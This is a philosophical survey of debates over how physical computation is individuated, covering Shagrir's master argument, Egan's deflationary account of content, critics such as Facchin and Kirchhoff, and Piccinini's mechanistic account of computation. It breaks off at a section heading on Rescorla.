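If we exchange 0 and 1 throughout a function's table, in both the inputs and the outputs, we get the function's dual. OR is the dual of AND. A few functions are self-dual, meaning that they are their own duals. Negation, the simplest useful example, takes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, and the exchange gives back the same two entries. Another is three-input majority, which outputs whichever value at least two of its inputs have. A gate that computes majority when high is 1 also computes it when high is 0, so we don't have to know which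 value high stands for to know that the gate computes majority.

Fresco and colleagues use a standard count to show how rare self-dual functions are. A Boolean function takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 0 or 1 for every possible combination of them. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions of *n* inputs. A self-dual function must give opposite outputs for opposite combinations, such as 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0. The combinations form 2ⁿ⁻¹ opposite pairs, and the output for one member of a pair fixes the output for the other, so 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹) of these functions are self-dual.

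For two inputs, 4 of the 16 functions are self-dual, and each of them ignores one input and copies or negates the other. So every two-input gate whose output depends on both inputs changes under the exchange. For three inputs, 16 of the 256 functions are self-dual, and for five the proportion falls to 1 in 65,536. Fresco and his colleagues conclude that indeterminacy becomes more common as functions take more inputs. But their count gives every function equal weight, and engineers and evolution don't select functions at random. For example, the exchange turns Block's adding device into something else, but it leaves intact the slightly larger circuit that engineers use to add two digits and a third carried over from the previous column. One output of that circuit is the majority of its three inputs, and the other is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Both functions are self-dual.

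The result covers only uniform exchanges, which apply to every input and output at once. If high voltage counts as 1 at the input of a NOT gate and as 0 at the output, the gate copies its input. Regrouping voltages can also change which function a gate computes, even if that function is self-dual. A three-input gate might emit a high voltage if at least two inputs are high, a low voltage if all three are low, and a middle voltage otherwise. With the threshold at 5 volts, it computes majority, and it still does after any uniform exchange. With the threshold at 2.5 volts, it computes OR. Shagrir cites Fresco and his colleagues to support the claim that rival descriptions of a large circuit are very unlikely to be equivalent, but their theorem is about exchanges, and his own examples depend on regrouping.

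### The master argument

Shagrir set out his argument in 2001 for cognitive systems and later extended it to physical systems in general. He calls it "the master argument" in *In defense of the semantic view of computation*. The version in his 2022 book has four steps:

1. A physical system may implement several automata at the same time.
2. When we classify a system by what it computes, we may count one of these automata in one context and another in a different context.
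3. So something must determine which automaton counts in a given context.
4. What determines this is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

He concludes that content helps determine which computation a system performs. The three-level gates establish the first step, and the third follows from the first two, so the argument depends mostly on the second and fourth.

To support the second step, Shagrir imagines two people who each use a device for addition. Only one of the devices also implements the pair of OR gates, but he thinks we would certainly say that both perform the same computation. If the owner of the device with the OR gates later gives it a task that relies on them, the two devices no longer compute the same thing, although nothing inside either has changed.

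Shagrir thinks that a science of the mind needs this way of classifying systems. Suppose that Mary and Paul use the same automaton to judge depth, but one of Mary's neurones has three levels of activity, so her visual system also implements a second automaton. If every implemented automaton counted, Mary and Paul would be performing different computations. Brains differ in many small ways, and Shagrir warns that a theory of vision might then fail to generalise across people. That is a good reason for psychologists to ignore the extra automaton, but it is less clearly a reason to think that Mary's visual system doesn't compute it. Shagrir says explicitly that he is describing the notion of computation that cognitive scientists use.

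Shagrir agrees that two devices can implement the same automaton, just as a piece of wood and a piece of metal can have the same temperature. But if one device is adding and the other is using its OR gates, they perform different computations, so implementing the adding automaton is not enough to make adding the device's computation. Some further fact has to single out one automaton, even though no such fact is needed to single out temperature from an object's other properties.

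He reaches the fourth step mainly by elimination. The voltages can't single out one automaton, since both rest on the same voltages. In 2001 he also ruled out the mechanisms that feed signals into a cognitive system. He argues that if surgeons replaced the parts that turn light into nerve signals with others that delivered the same information, the visual system would still perform the same computation. That leaves conscious experiences and features of the environment that correlate with the system's states. He thinks we associate these with content. This last step is the weakest, because a feature of the environment may correlate with a state, or matter to how the system works, without being what the state represents.

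He also argues for the step directly. Suppose that a sensor's low and middle outputs both represent apples, and its high output represents oranges. The low and middle outputs are then grouped together, and the threshold lies at 5 volts. If we move the sensor to a place where the middle output represents oranges, the threshold drops to 2.5 volts. Shagrir thinks it reasonable to say that the sensor now performs a different computation.

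All of these systems have content, so the examples may show only that content matters in systems that have it, which Rescorla and Burge already accept. Shagrir replies that they would have to say what removes the indeterminacy in systems without content. He also relies on a separate argument that such systems don't compute at all, because content is what distinguishes laptops and brains from stomachs and hurricanes. Sometimes the rival automata have the same inputs and outputs, so only the content of internal states could decide between them. If those states have no content, he accepts that what the system computes is "truly" indeterminate.

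### Visex and audex

If the argument works, exact physical duplicates can perform different computations. Shagrir illustrates this with a thought experiment adapted from Martin Davies. Visex is a part of the visual system that uses the slight differences between the images in the two eyes to work out how far away things are. Some remote creatures have a part of their auditory system, audex, that has exactly the same microscopic structure as visex but works out some property of sounds. If an audex were moved into the place of a visex, it would compute depth.

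Davies held that the visex and the audex perform different computations because different theories cover them, one as part of a visual system and the other as part of an auditory system. Egan replied that they represent different things but have the same formal structure, and therefore perform the same computation. Shagrir agrees with Egan about the case as Davies describes it, but thinks that both Davies and Egan overlooked another possibility.

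Suppose receptors in visex fire at 0–5 millivolts for one intensity of light and at 5–10 millivolts for another. In audex, the same receptors fire at 0–2.5 millivolts for one intensity of sound and at 2.5–10 millivolts for another. (Shagrir grants that rates of firing would be more realistic.) Components that work as AND gates in visex may then work as OR gates in audex. Each module implements both automata, but a theory of vision would describe visex by one, and a theory of hearing would describe audex by the other.

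In this case the computation depends on facts outside the module, but perhaps not on facts outside the creature, because content might depend on how the module is connected to the rest of the brain. Shagrir concedes this in his 2001 paper, though Davies and Egan appear to accept that the content of perception depends on the outside world.

Shagrir denies that any of this makes computation depend on the observer. Scientists can choose whether to study how visex extracts depth, but their choice doesn't affect whether it does. This defence works better for eyes than for adding machines, whose states get their content at least partly from designers and users. Shagrir accepts that some facts about what a laptop computes depend on people in this way, but he holds that facts about which automata it implements do not.

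### How much meaning the argument needs

Sprevak requires only minimal content. A state must refer to something, but no thinking agent has to be involved. Shagrir requires even less in one respect, because his argument depends only on whether a system's states have the same or different content. If low and middle outputs represent green things and high outputs represent red things, the threshold is at 5 volts, and it stays there if we replace the green and red things with apples and oranges. In 2001 he called such patterns of sameness and difference "formal content."

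Shagrir's view therefore falls between Burge's and Egan's. Burge treats every difference in content as a difference in computation, while Egan holds that differences in what states represent in the world never change the computation. In a recent commentary, *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir accepts that computational theories don't refer to specific content but still holds that specific content determines which mathematical function a system computes.

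He also doesn't rely on any particular theory of content. A laptop's states may get their content from its users, while a neuron's content may depend on what makes it fire. The states don't need sentence-like structure, and often only the inputs and outputs need content. But he thinks a state must be able to misrepresent, as when a horse in bad light causes a state that represents cows.

Egan asked Shagrir why patterns of sameness and difference should count as content. He replied that they are patterns among the things represented, and that even if they aren't themselves content, changing what particular states represent would still change the pattern. This reply is fair if content is what groups the states. But the argument needs so little content that it is easier to suppose something else could group them in the same way.

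Critics generally grant that one system can implement several automata, and attack either the second step or the fourth. Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo reject the second because they think a three-level gate has the same, more basic computational structure whatever we use it for. Piccinini accepts that the computation may vary with context but rejects the fourth step, because he thinks facts outside the system other than content can select the automaton. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, also propose an alternative to content, which is teleological function, or what a system is for.

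## Egan: meaning as a gloss on a mathematical theory

Shagrir and Sprevak use content to choose between rival descriptions of a machine. Frances Egan has argued since the early 1990s that computational theories of the mind don't need this help. She thinks that what a state represents in the world belongs to an informal commentary on a theory, and that the theory is complete without it. The fullest version of her view is her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, reduces it to three claims:

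- We can treat a mental or neural state as a representation without supposing that a special relation connects it to what it is about.
- Content is not essential to a state. A state of the very same kind could have had different content, or none.
- People always ascribe content for practical reasons. It is a useful way to describe features of the mind that aren't themselves about anything.

These claims concern only content, but Egan is a realist about vehicles. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), she compares vehicles to genes. Theorists of the mind group neural states by what they do in a cognitive process, just as biologists group chemical structures by the proteins they help produce.

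### Two mappings

Egan describes computing with two mappings. The realization function groups a system's physical states into vehicles, and the interpretation function pairs those vehicles with content. Her 2025 book includes the example of a device that adds 53 and 47:

| Level | First input | Second input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Vehicles | numeral "53" | numeral "47" | numeral "100" |
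| Physical states | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ |

The realization function maps the bottom row to the middle row, and it may map many slightly different electrical states to the numeral "53". The interpretation function maps the middle row to the top. The device computes addition if the states paired with any two numbers cause it to enter the state paired with their sum, at least over a large enough range of numbers.

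The numbers in the top row are the device's mathematical content. Neither mapping specifies whether 53 and 47 are numbers of apples or of dollars. Apples and dollars would be distal content, which is about things outside the system. (Egan's own term is "cognitive content", which also covers such things as the angles of an animal's joints.)

### Marr's edge detector

Egan's favourite example comes from David Marr's *Vision* (1982), which includes a theory of how the eye first filters an image. Marr describes the filter with a formula:

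∇²*G* ∗ *I*(*x*, *y*)

Here *I*(*x*, *y*) is the light intensity at each point of the image. *G* is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights, and the asterisk means that the filter blurs the image by using these weights to average each point with its neighbours. The Laplacian, ∇², then measures how sharply the intensity curves at each point.

A single row of points shows why this helps to find edges. Suppose the intensities are 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, and ignore the blurring. For each point that has two neighbours, add the neighbours together and subtract twice the point's own value. The results are 0, 6, −6, 0. The sign changes where the light jumps from 2 to 8. Marr and Ellen Hildreth called such changes zero-crossings, and their model of edge detection locates them.

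On Egan's account, a complete computational theory of this filter has five parts:

- **The function computed.** This is the formula, which takes an array of intensities to an array of filtered values.
- **The algorithm.** There are many ways to work out the same function, and the theory has to specify which one the system uses.
- **The vehicles.** These are the structures that the algorithm builds and changes.
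- **The physical realization.** The theory has to explain how cells in the retina realize the vehicles and the steps.
- **The ecological facts.** In our surroundings, sharp changes of intensity that show up at several degrees of blurring usually come from something physical, such as the boundary of an object.

Together these parts explain how the filter helps an animal see where things are. None of them includes the claim that a state represents an edge. Egan calls that claim a gloss, meaning an informal description that accompanies the theory without being part of it.

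In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan (2014) stresses that the formula would still describe the filter if it were part of an ear, or in a world where light behaved differently. She makes the same point about Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. A sailor can use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure if he knows where his ship and the treasure lie relative to his home port.

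### The dispute with Burge

In 1986 Tyler Burge argued that Marr's theory classifies perceptual states partly by the creature's environment. If so, two physical duplicates in different surroundings could be in different perceptual states. Burge's opponents usually looked for narrow content that the duplicates share. In *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, Egan (1992) rejected both sides' assumption that perceptual states have their contents essentially. If they don't, their content can vary with the environment while the states themselves stay the same.

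To show that the states do stay the same, she appeals to the realization function, which depends only on a system's physical features. Any realization function that fits one duplicate also fits the other, so a theorist can have no computational reason to assign a symbol to one and withhold it from the other. This establishes that duplicates allow the same groupings. But Shagrir's three-level gates each allow more than one grouping, so the environment might still select among them. (Egan replied to Shagrir in 2026 that the outside facts in such cases are causal, not semantic.)

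Those who side with Burge also point out that the visual system seems to rely on assumptions about its surroundings. Shimon Ullman proved that three different views of four points that don't all lie in one plane are enough to recover their arrangement in space, if the points belong to a rigid body. A visual system that uses this method in effect assumes that most things are rigid. Egan replies that the assumption is "built in" only in the sense that the method works where the assumption is true. The same mechanism could run in a world of soft, shifting objects, but the organism using it would be misled and might not survive long.

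Egan also appeals to Marr's text. Marr accepted the formula as an adequate description of what the retina does. He called some of the earliest structures "edges" and "bars", but warned that individually they don't reliably match anything physical in the scene. This is good evidence about the first stages of vision, but weaker evidence about later stages, whose outputs do match physical features. At those stages, theorists often identify a state by what it represents because they haven't yet worked out the algorithm. Egan says a computational theorist is committed to the existence of a formal description that could replace such talk. That is reasonable to expect, but it hasn't yet been confirmed for the unfinished parts of the theory.

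### Visua on another planet

In her 2014 paper, Egan illustrates her position with a story adapted from Gabriel Segal. Visua, like Shagrir's visex, is a mechanism that works out depth from the images in the two eyes. On Earth its states vary with the edges of objects, so scientists describe them as representing edges. Twin Visua is a physical duplicate of Visua on a planet where light behaves differently. Its states vary with shadows instead, and tracking shadows helps creatures there see what is around them. The two mechanisms compute the same function by the same algorithm with the same hardware.

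Egan imagines a publisher who wants to sell the same textbook on both planets. Neither "edge" nor "shadow" applies on both, so the textbook's author invents "edgedow", a property that covers both. Sales on Earth fall because readers dislike the new word and need an appendix to get from edgedows back to how people on Earth see edges. The publisher goes back to a separate book for each planet, with the same account of the mechanism but a different account of content. Egan concludes that a theorist chooses content partly to suit an audience and its questions, and that a science written for every possible environment probably wouldn't mention anything like ordinary content.

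The story shows that an author could change the content and leave the mathematics alone. But it stipulates that Visua and Twin Visua are the same computational mechanism, which someone like Burge needn't accept. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, makes a similar complaint about the book. Even if a visual system and an auditory system both compute Marr's function, their states may not be of the same kind. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where. Egan's best answer is in *Explaining Representation*, her reply to Mohan Matthen, where she says that we find out how a theory classifies states by examining actual models and what they imply about other circumstances. Marr's filter supports her view on that test, but one example doesn't show how every theory of the mind classifies states.

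### What the frog's eye represents

A frog will snap at any small dark thing that moves across its field of view, usually a fly. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the state that triggers the snap represents a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. All three normally occur together, so asking what causes the state doesn't help. Asking what the state evolved to detect hasn't settled the matter either, since supporters of that approach have defended each of the three answers.

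Egan thinks the answer depends on what a scientist is trying to explain. Egan's précis pairs each content with a purpose:

| What the scientist wants to explain | Suitable content |
|---|---|
| The frog's place in its environment | fly |
| How the process helps the frog survive | food |
| How the prey-catching mechanism works | small dark moving thing |

Causal facts still limit how scientists can interpret a system's states. Nobody could justify interpreting the states as share prices, for example, unless they tracked the market. Scientists then choose among the remaining interpretations according to their purposes.

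Orlandi finds this unpersuasive, because our inability to specify exactly what an animal's neurones represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that the rest is up to us. Some contents are more plausible than others because of how the mechanism works and where the animal lives. Egan can agree, since her ecological facts include such things. They disagree about the choice those facts leave open. Orlandi is right that the frog's neurones might have a real but imprecise content, which "fly" and "food" both describe too precisely. Egan would then be right that the choice between those words depends on someone's purposes, but wrong to conclude that all content does.

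### What the gloss is for

If the theory is complete without distal content, Egan has to explain why scientists keep mentioning that content. Her main answer is that they begin with questions about abilities, such as how an animal sees where things are, and we ordinarily describe those abilities in terms of meaning. A theory that describes only filters and arrays doesn't obviously answer such a question, and the gloss shows how it does.

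The gloss also lets us sort a mechanism's runs into successes and errors. Suppose we assign the content "fly" to the frog's state. If a pellet triggers the state, the frog has misrepresented the pellet as a fly. Similarly, a person's visual system may mistake a shadow for an edge in poor light. The filter still computes its usual function, so this is an error only relative to the task of seeing what is there.

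Distal content also helps students follow what happens at each stage, and it can stand in for a part of the theory that nobody has worked out. For example, a researcher may write "edge" for a structure she expects to find and replace the word with a fuller description later. Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue, against Egan, that neuroscientists rely on content much more heavily than this when they identify vehicles.

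Noam Chomsky had already argued that talk of content in theories like Marr's is only informal presentation. Egan agrees, but thinks Chomsky undervalued this talk, because without the gloss it provides, nobody could show that such a theory explains an ability.

A reader of Egan's précis objected that this gives meaning too large a role for it to be kept out of the theory. If the scientist starts from an ability described in terms of meaning, and uses that description to decide which correlations matter, then the theory already depends on an interpretation. Egan replied that the thing to be explained is described that way, but the explanation need not be. She seems right. A chemist can explain why a wine tastes sour by describing its acids, without putting tastes into the chemistry. The reader is right that purposes help determine which ecological facts a theory includes, but those facts are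 still about causes and correlations.

In *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Chirimuuta questions how much follows about minds from Egan's claim about computational theories. If scientific explanations by their nature include only causes, we should expect them to leave out meaning, and its absence gives us no reason to think it is less real than causes. This doesn't undermine Egan's claim about computational theories, but it makes it harder to infer her broader claim that mental states have no content apart from a gloss.

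### Matthen: content explains what people do

In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen argues that distal content helps explain people's responses. Suppose that spheres usually produce a certain output, C, in the visual system, and that a clever lighting effect can produce it too. People cup their hands when they reach for something that produces C, and they expect it to roll if they see it on a slope. Matthen thinks that if the link between C and such responses is innate, then people take these things to be spheres and respond as they do for that reason. The gloss would then describe something in the person, not just the theorist's interests.

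Egan's 2020 paper suggests she would reply that content seems to explain a state's causes and effects because it picks out a noticeable part of them. On this view, a theorist could instead describe the link between C and the cupped hands as one state causing another, and add that C usually comes from spheres. This works well for the hands but is harder to apply to the expectation that the thing will roll, because an expectation is itself about something. Egan would need the theory to also explain the expectation without mentioning content, and no existing theory does that for expectations in general.

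Much of Egan's published reply concerns a different complaint, that she neglects the environment. She says that Marr's advice to study the environment is about method. Studying it helps scientists work out which function a system computes, but doesn't make the environment part of what the system is. Matthen had also objected that networks of neurones are too noisy to compute an exact function. Egan answers that pocket calculators are noisy too, and that any physical system computes a function only if we idealize.

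### Facchin: trouble with the numbers

In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Marco Facchin (2024) uses Egan's own standards to criticise her account. Egan criticises other theories because they can't fix a state's content without appeal to someone's purposes. She can accept this for distal content, which is only a gloss. But mathematical content is part of the theory, so Facchin thinks it should be determinate and have a basis in nature.

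He argues that it has neither. If a device adds any two numbers from 1 to 9, we can also pair its vehicles with presidents of the United States, in order of office, instead of with numbers. The run that took 7 and 9 to 16 then takes Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln, and the device fits both descriptions perfectly. Knowing the function doesn't always help us tell what the vehicles represent either, since a negation gate computes negation whichever of its values stands for true.

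Matthen is more hopeful about finding a natural basis. He describes a retinal cell that fires faster when the centre of its patch is bright and the surround is dark, and slower in the opposite case. As an edge passes over the patch, the cell's firing goes above, below or back to its resting rate, and we can write these responses as 1, −1 and 0. Experimenters can check this without mentioning meaning. But they are checking only how the cell responds, and they could label those responses with three presidents as accurately as with three numbers.

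According to Shagrir, Egan's book dismisses such deviant interpretations because they don't explain anything. Mathematical content is meant to describe the causal organization behind an ability, and interpreting the system in terms of presidents doesn't help with that. This reply works well against the presidents interpretation because we already know a great deal about addition, while all we know about the operation on presidents is what we copy from addition. It works less well when both interpretations are familiar, as with a gate that can be interpreted as computing either AND or OR.

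Facchin also suspects that Egan's account is circular. Egan seems to hold that a system computes a function because it represents certain numbers, and that it represents those numbers because of what it computes. She can avoid the circle by denying both claims. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan calls mathematical content a "trivial consequence" of describing a system as computing a function. To say that a device adds is already to say that its states stand for addends and sums, so neither fact has to explain the other.

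His other argument concerns neural networks that classify images. Engineers can change an image so slightly that people see no difference, and the network will label it wrongly with high confidence. When one network mislabels an altered image, others often make the same error, even if they have different numbers of layers and different weights. Facchin points out that these errors surprised engineers, even though they had built the networks to compute a known kind of function. Since networks with different internal numbers make the same mistakes, he concludes that mathematical content can't explain them. He thinks the available explanations rely on distal content. For example, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone propose that the networks don't distinguish looking *like* something from looking like it *is* that thing, as a plush toy may look like a tiger without appearing to be one.

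This argument is less convincing than the one about presidents. Every such classifier turns images into probabilities for labels, so that description doesn't identify the function a particular network computes. Egan assigns mathematical content to the function's inputs and outputs, and two networks that give the same wrong label to the same image match in both for that image, however different their weights are. We still need to explain why training produces networks that match in this way. In another explanation Facchin cites, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues propose that networks rely on patterns that predict the right label in ordinary images but that small changes can disrupt. Ilyas and colleagues define these patterns mathematically, and Egan could count their presence in ordinary images among the ecological facts. Facchin objects that their notion of a small change reflects what looks similar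 to people. That is true, and we also need to know what an image shows to call a label wrong. But these facts help specify what needs explaining, and Egan allows distal content in that specification.

### Kirchhoff: is the mathematics literally true?

Michael Kirchhoff thinks Egan's realism about computation is unjustified. In *The Idealized Mind*, Kirchhoff (2025) suggests that neural computation and neural representation may be useful idealizations, like the point objects of physics. He accuses Egan of mistaking the mathematics of the scientist's model for a property of the brain.

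In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff uses Marr's filter to argue that the mathematics idealises what neurones do. The formula treats light as a smooth, noise-free quantity, applies the weights over an infinite area and allows infinite precision, none of which neurones can do. He compares it to the ideal gas law, which leaves out the forces between molecules. Physicists use that law without concluding that real gases lack such forces.

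Egan accepts that the formula idealizes, but says it can still be approximately true. If noise were enough to show that brains don't compute, it would also show that laptops don't, and there would be no physical computers. Kirchhoff answers that his argument is about biology and doesn't depend on what we say about laptops. But he concedes that artificial systems need idealization too, so he needs another reason for treating the two differently.

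Egan could also replace the formula with the function an engineer would program for Marr's filter, which uses a finite grid of points and rounds the results. The claim that the retina computes this function, to within a stated margin of error, might be literally true. Egan then wouldn't have to attribute infinite precision to the retina, because it would only be a feature of one convenient way to write the theory.

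Kirchhoff has a better objection, which doesn't depend on noise. Egan says that a calculator adds if we can interpret its causal organization as addition. He replies that we can interpret a system in many ways, and that it must also be *true* that the system computes the function. Egan asks what more there could be: "We can’t somehow force the mathematics into the world." That answer would be sufficient if only one function fitted each system, but several often do, so she needs to say whether it is equally true that the system computes each of them.

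### Is mathematical content a concession?

Egan has changed how she describes mathematical content. In 1992 she placed all interpretation outside the theory, including the pairing of an adder's states with numbers. By 2014 she held that, within the theory, computational states represent mathematical objects and have this content essentially, though she added that scientists choose it for practical reasons. Her later position sounds like a concession to the semantic view, since it makes one kind of content essential to a computation.

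More recently she has played this down. In the précis she sees little point in asking whether neural structures really represent particular vectors. Her book compares mathematical content to measurement. We use the number seven to describe the mass of a seven-gram object, but the object doesn't represent seven. Orlandi reasonably asks whether something like this deserves to be called content.

If mathematical content works like a scale of measurement, Egan has conceded nothing to the semantic view. But then AND and OR may be two descriptions of one gate, much as 100 °C and 212 °F are two descriptions of one temperature, and the function she calls essential is partly a matter of notation. Shagrir concludes that on this reading mathematical content would be a gloss too. If AND and OR are instead different computations, something has to determine which one the gate performs, and Shagrir can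 argue that distal content does. The measurement reading fits Egan's recent work better. She would have to give up the claim that mathematical content is essential, but she could keep her realism about vehicles and causal organization.

Errors in calculation are harder to fit into this picture. Egan allows that a malfunctioning device can fail to compute its mathematical function correctly. Suppose a faulty calculator always gives 101 for 53 + 47. Its causal organization matches a function that differs from addition only in that sum, and it computes this other function without error. Egan can call the fault a departure from an idealized description of the device as an adder. But the causal organization alone doesn't determine that idealization, which we choose because the calculator is *for* adding.

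## Piccinini: computation as a kind of mechanism

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation includes facts about what a machine is for, such as that a calculator is for adding. He thinks we can state these facts without saying what the machine's vehicles represent.

In *Does Computation Require Representation?* Piccinini grants that most computations manipulate representations, and he doesn't deny that brains represent things. He denies both that computation requires representation and that the content of representations determines which computation takes place. One of his examples is a computer that alphabetizes meaningless strings of letters.

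In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2007) lists what he expects of a theory of computation. Whether a system computes should be a matter of fact. The theory should count calculators, but not hurricanes, as computing systems. It should also explain how a system's inner computations produce its behaviour, how a computation can go wrong, and why a programmable computer can do more than a calculator.

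### Parts, functions and organization

A mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, what each one does for the whole, and how their arrangement gives the system its abilities. Biologists explain the heart this way. Its chambers contract in turn and its valves stop blood from flowing back, so it pumps blood in one direction. A calculator can be explained the same way. It has keys, memory, a processor and a display, and the processor consists of circuits made of logic gates. An engineer can also explain a gate in terms of electric currents, but that explanation is not computational, because a gate has no parts that compute.

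Piccinini uses a circuit that adds two four-digit binary strings to show why arrangement matters. If the strings are 0011 and 0001, the circuit adds the rightmost pair, 1 and 1, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The next pair, 1 and 0, plus the carry, again gives 0 and a carry of 1. The third pair plus the carry gives 1, and the last pair gives 0, so the output is 0100. Each pair has to reach the right component, and the carries have to arrive in time. If all the carries arrived too late, the same gates would produce 0010. Piccinini treats this as an operation on strings of numerals, so he doesn't have to say that 0100 stands for four.

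Sabrina Haimovici objected in 2013 that an explanation can't be both mechanistic and computational. An explanation that leaves out what the gates are made of is only a sketch of a mechanism, but one that includes it no longer covers machines built from other materials. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, answers that a diagram of gates describes real causal structure, which devices made of different materials can share. Neuroscientists also leave out detail when they explain what the hippocampus does for memory, since they don't mean one particular person's hippocampus. This answer seems sufficient, because the diagram is still false of any device that lacks parts that work as it describes.

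### The definition, clause by clause

Piccinini's best-known definition of computation is in his book *Physical Computation* (2015). As Shagrir quotes it, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism with teleological functions, one of which is to manipulate vehicles by a rule that depends only on differences between portions of the vehicles.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping is its teleological function, or what it is for. On Piccinini's account, a trait or artefact has a function if it makes a stable contribution to a goal of organisms. Survival is one such goal, and pumping contributes to it while the noise does not. Goals can also be subjective, so a calculator can get its function from what people want to do with it. Piccinini treats errors in computing as failures to perform a function, as when a calculator gives the wrong sum.

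Many philosophers instead explain functions by history. On their view, hearts are for pumping because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive. Piccinini wants functions to depend on what a system can do now, so that a visual system with no evolutionary past would still compute. In *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, Coelho Mollo shares most of Piccinini's account but prefers to explain functions by history. He accepts that one system might compute while a physically identical one does not. He compares them to a one-euro coin and a perfect counterfeit, which works just as well in a ticket machine but didn't come from an authorised mint.

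The vehicles must also be medium-independent, meaning that the rule depends only on differences along certain dimensions of the vehicles and not on what they are made of. Piccinini later illustrates this by contrasting a mousetrap with an exponentiator, as Fuentes reports. A mousetrap can use a spring, or a laser that drops a cage, but it must always act on a mouse. An exponentiator takes two values, *X* and *Y*, and returns *X* to the power *Y*. Both the machine and the values can take any physical form that allows enough distinguishable states. So the mousetrap is multiply realizable, meaning that different kinds of mechanism can do its job, but only the exponentiator is medium-independent.

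A rule is a mapping from inputs, and perhaps internal states, to outputs. The system has to conform to the rule but need not represent it.

| System | Is it a mechanism with functions? | Is its job medium-independent? | Does it follow a suitable rule? | Does it compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Yes | Yes: its digits could be voltages, magnetic states or pulses of light | Yes | Yes |
| Stomach | Yes | No: it has to break down particular kinds of molecule | No: its processes depend on the chemistry of the food | No |
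| Planetary system | No: the planets aren't for anything | It has no job | It obeys physical laws, but nothing enters as an input and leaves as an output | No |
| Genuine random number generator | Yes | Yes: it produces digits | No: nothing specifies which digit comes next | No |

Piccinini considers describing digestion as computation, with bites of food as the digits and the order in which an animal eats them making them a string. But bites come in indefinitely many sizes and compositions, and chewing and digestive fluids soon destroy most of the differences between them. The order of bites also hardly matters to digestion, whereas a computer has to be able to treat 01 and 10 differently. Piccinini doesn't claim to have proved that stomachs don't compute, and leaves the question to the science of digestion.

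The random number generator in the table relies on a truly random process. A laptop usually produces its "random" numbers by applying a rule to a starting value, which is an ordinary computation. Shagrir objects that even a truly random generator follows rules of a sort, since someone presses a button and a digit comes out. He adds that computer scientists accept algorithms with random steps. Piccinini can reply that the input to such an algorithm still affects which outputs are likely, while the generator's digits don't depend on any input string.

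### From strings of digits to physical information

Piccinini's early papers, including "Computation without Representation" (2008), covered only digital computation. They defined computing as producing strings of digits from other strings of digits, where a digit is a state that the machine's components process as one of a finite number of types. This definition left out analog computers, which typically work on continuously varying quantities such as the rotation of a shaft. In 2007 Piccinini thought digital and analog computers shared a name partly by historical accident. He also argued that some neural networks compute and others don't.

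Piccinini's 2015 book widened the definition of computation. Strings of digits became one kind of vehicle among others, so analog computers and all neural networks now counted as computing systems. Piccinini had earlier taken no position on what functions are, but he now explained them in terms of contributions to goals.

The wider definition also fits his view of the brain. In 2013 he and Sonya Bahar argued that neural computation is a third kind, neither digital nor analog. Neurones communicate mainly by spikes, brief pulses of voltage. Spikes are separate events, so a series of them isn't a continuous signal. But they don't form strings of digits either, because what usually matters is their rate and exact timing, which can both vary by degrees.

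Piccinini had changed how he explained medium independence by the time of his 2020 book, *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*. According to Fuentes, he stopped referring to sensitivity to particular dimensions and instead required both the mechanism and its vehicles to be multiply realizable, as with the exponentiator.

Piccinini's next change was larger. He had rejected theories that define computing by a mapping between physical and abstract states, because he thought even their more sophisticated versions implied that everything computes. But in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Anderson and Piccinini argue that a mapping can be enough for computation if it meets the right physical constraints. The main constraint is that the physical states must carry exactly as much information about the computation as the abstract states paired with them. Putnam's rock seems to fail this test.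 The rock is never in the same physical state twice, so its state at 12:02 shows how far the run has progressed, which the recurring abstract state A does not.

Anderson and Piccinini conclude that there is a determinate fact about which computation a system performs, and that a brain computes only to the extent that it meets their physical standard. The new theory relies much less on what a system is for and more on how its physical states carry information, although the book still draws on the mechanistic account when it discusses brains. Piccinini does not use content to say what a computation is in either version.

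### No representation without computation

If we can identify computations without mentioning content, we can use them to explain content without going in a circle. Piccinini argues in *Physical Computation* that processing information requires computing, but not vice versa. In 2013, Marcin Miłkowski, another defender of the mechanistic account, reversed Fodor's slogan to "no representation without computation."

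Coelho Mollo argues that this reversal would help existing theories of representation. On one such theory, an internal state represents something by sharing its structure, as the distances between points on a map match the distances between places in a city. But structural resemblances are very common, so too many things count as representations, and each of them represents too much. Coelho Mollo proposes that only states that take part in computations should be candidates for representations. In the brain, this excludes blood vessels and glia, cells that support neurones but, as far as he knows, don't compute. A state's computational role also makes some contents implausible, because they wouldn't fit how the state interacts with other states.

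The reversal may also avoid an objection to theories that use evolutionary function to fix content. Critics say that evolution rewards useful behaviour, which need not involve accurate representation. An animal that flees from every shadow may do better than one that can tell which shadows are dangerous but reacts more slowly. If functions determine only which states compute, the objection no longer applies, because something else can determine what those states represent.

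Coelho Mollo offers a strategy rather than a finished theory, and he admits that narrowing the candidates doesn't by itself fix what each one represents. His claim is only about representation in cognition, so it doesn't imply that other representations, such as paintings, compute. The strategy works only if we can say which brain processes have the function of computing without first saying what they represent.

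### Rescorla: is the mechanistic level needed for minds?

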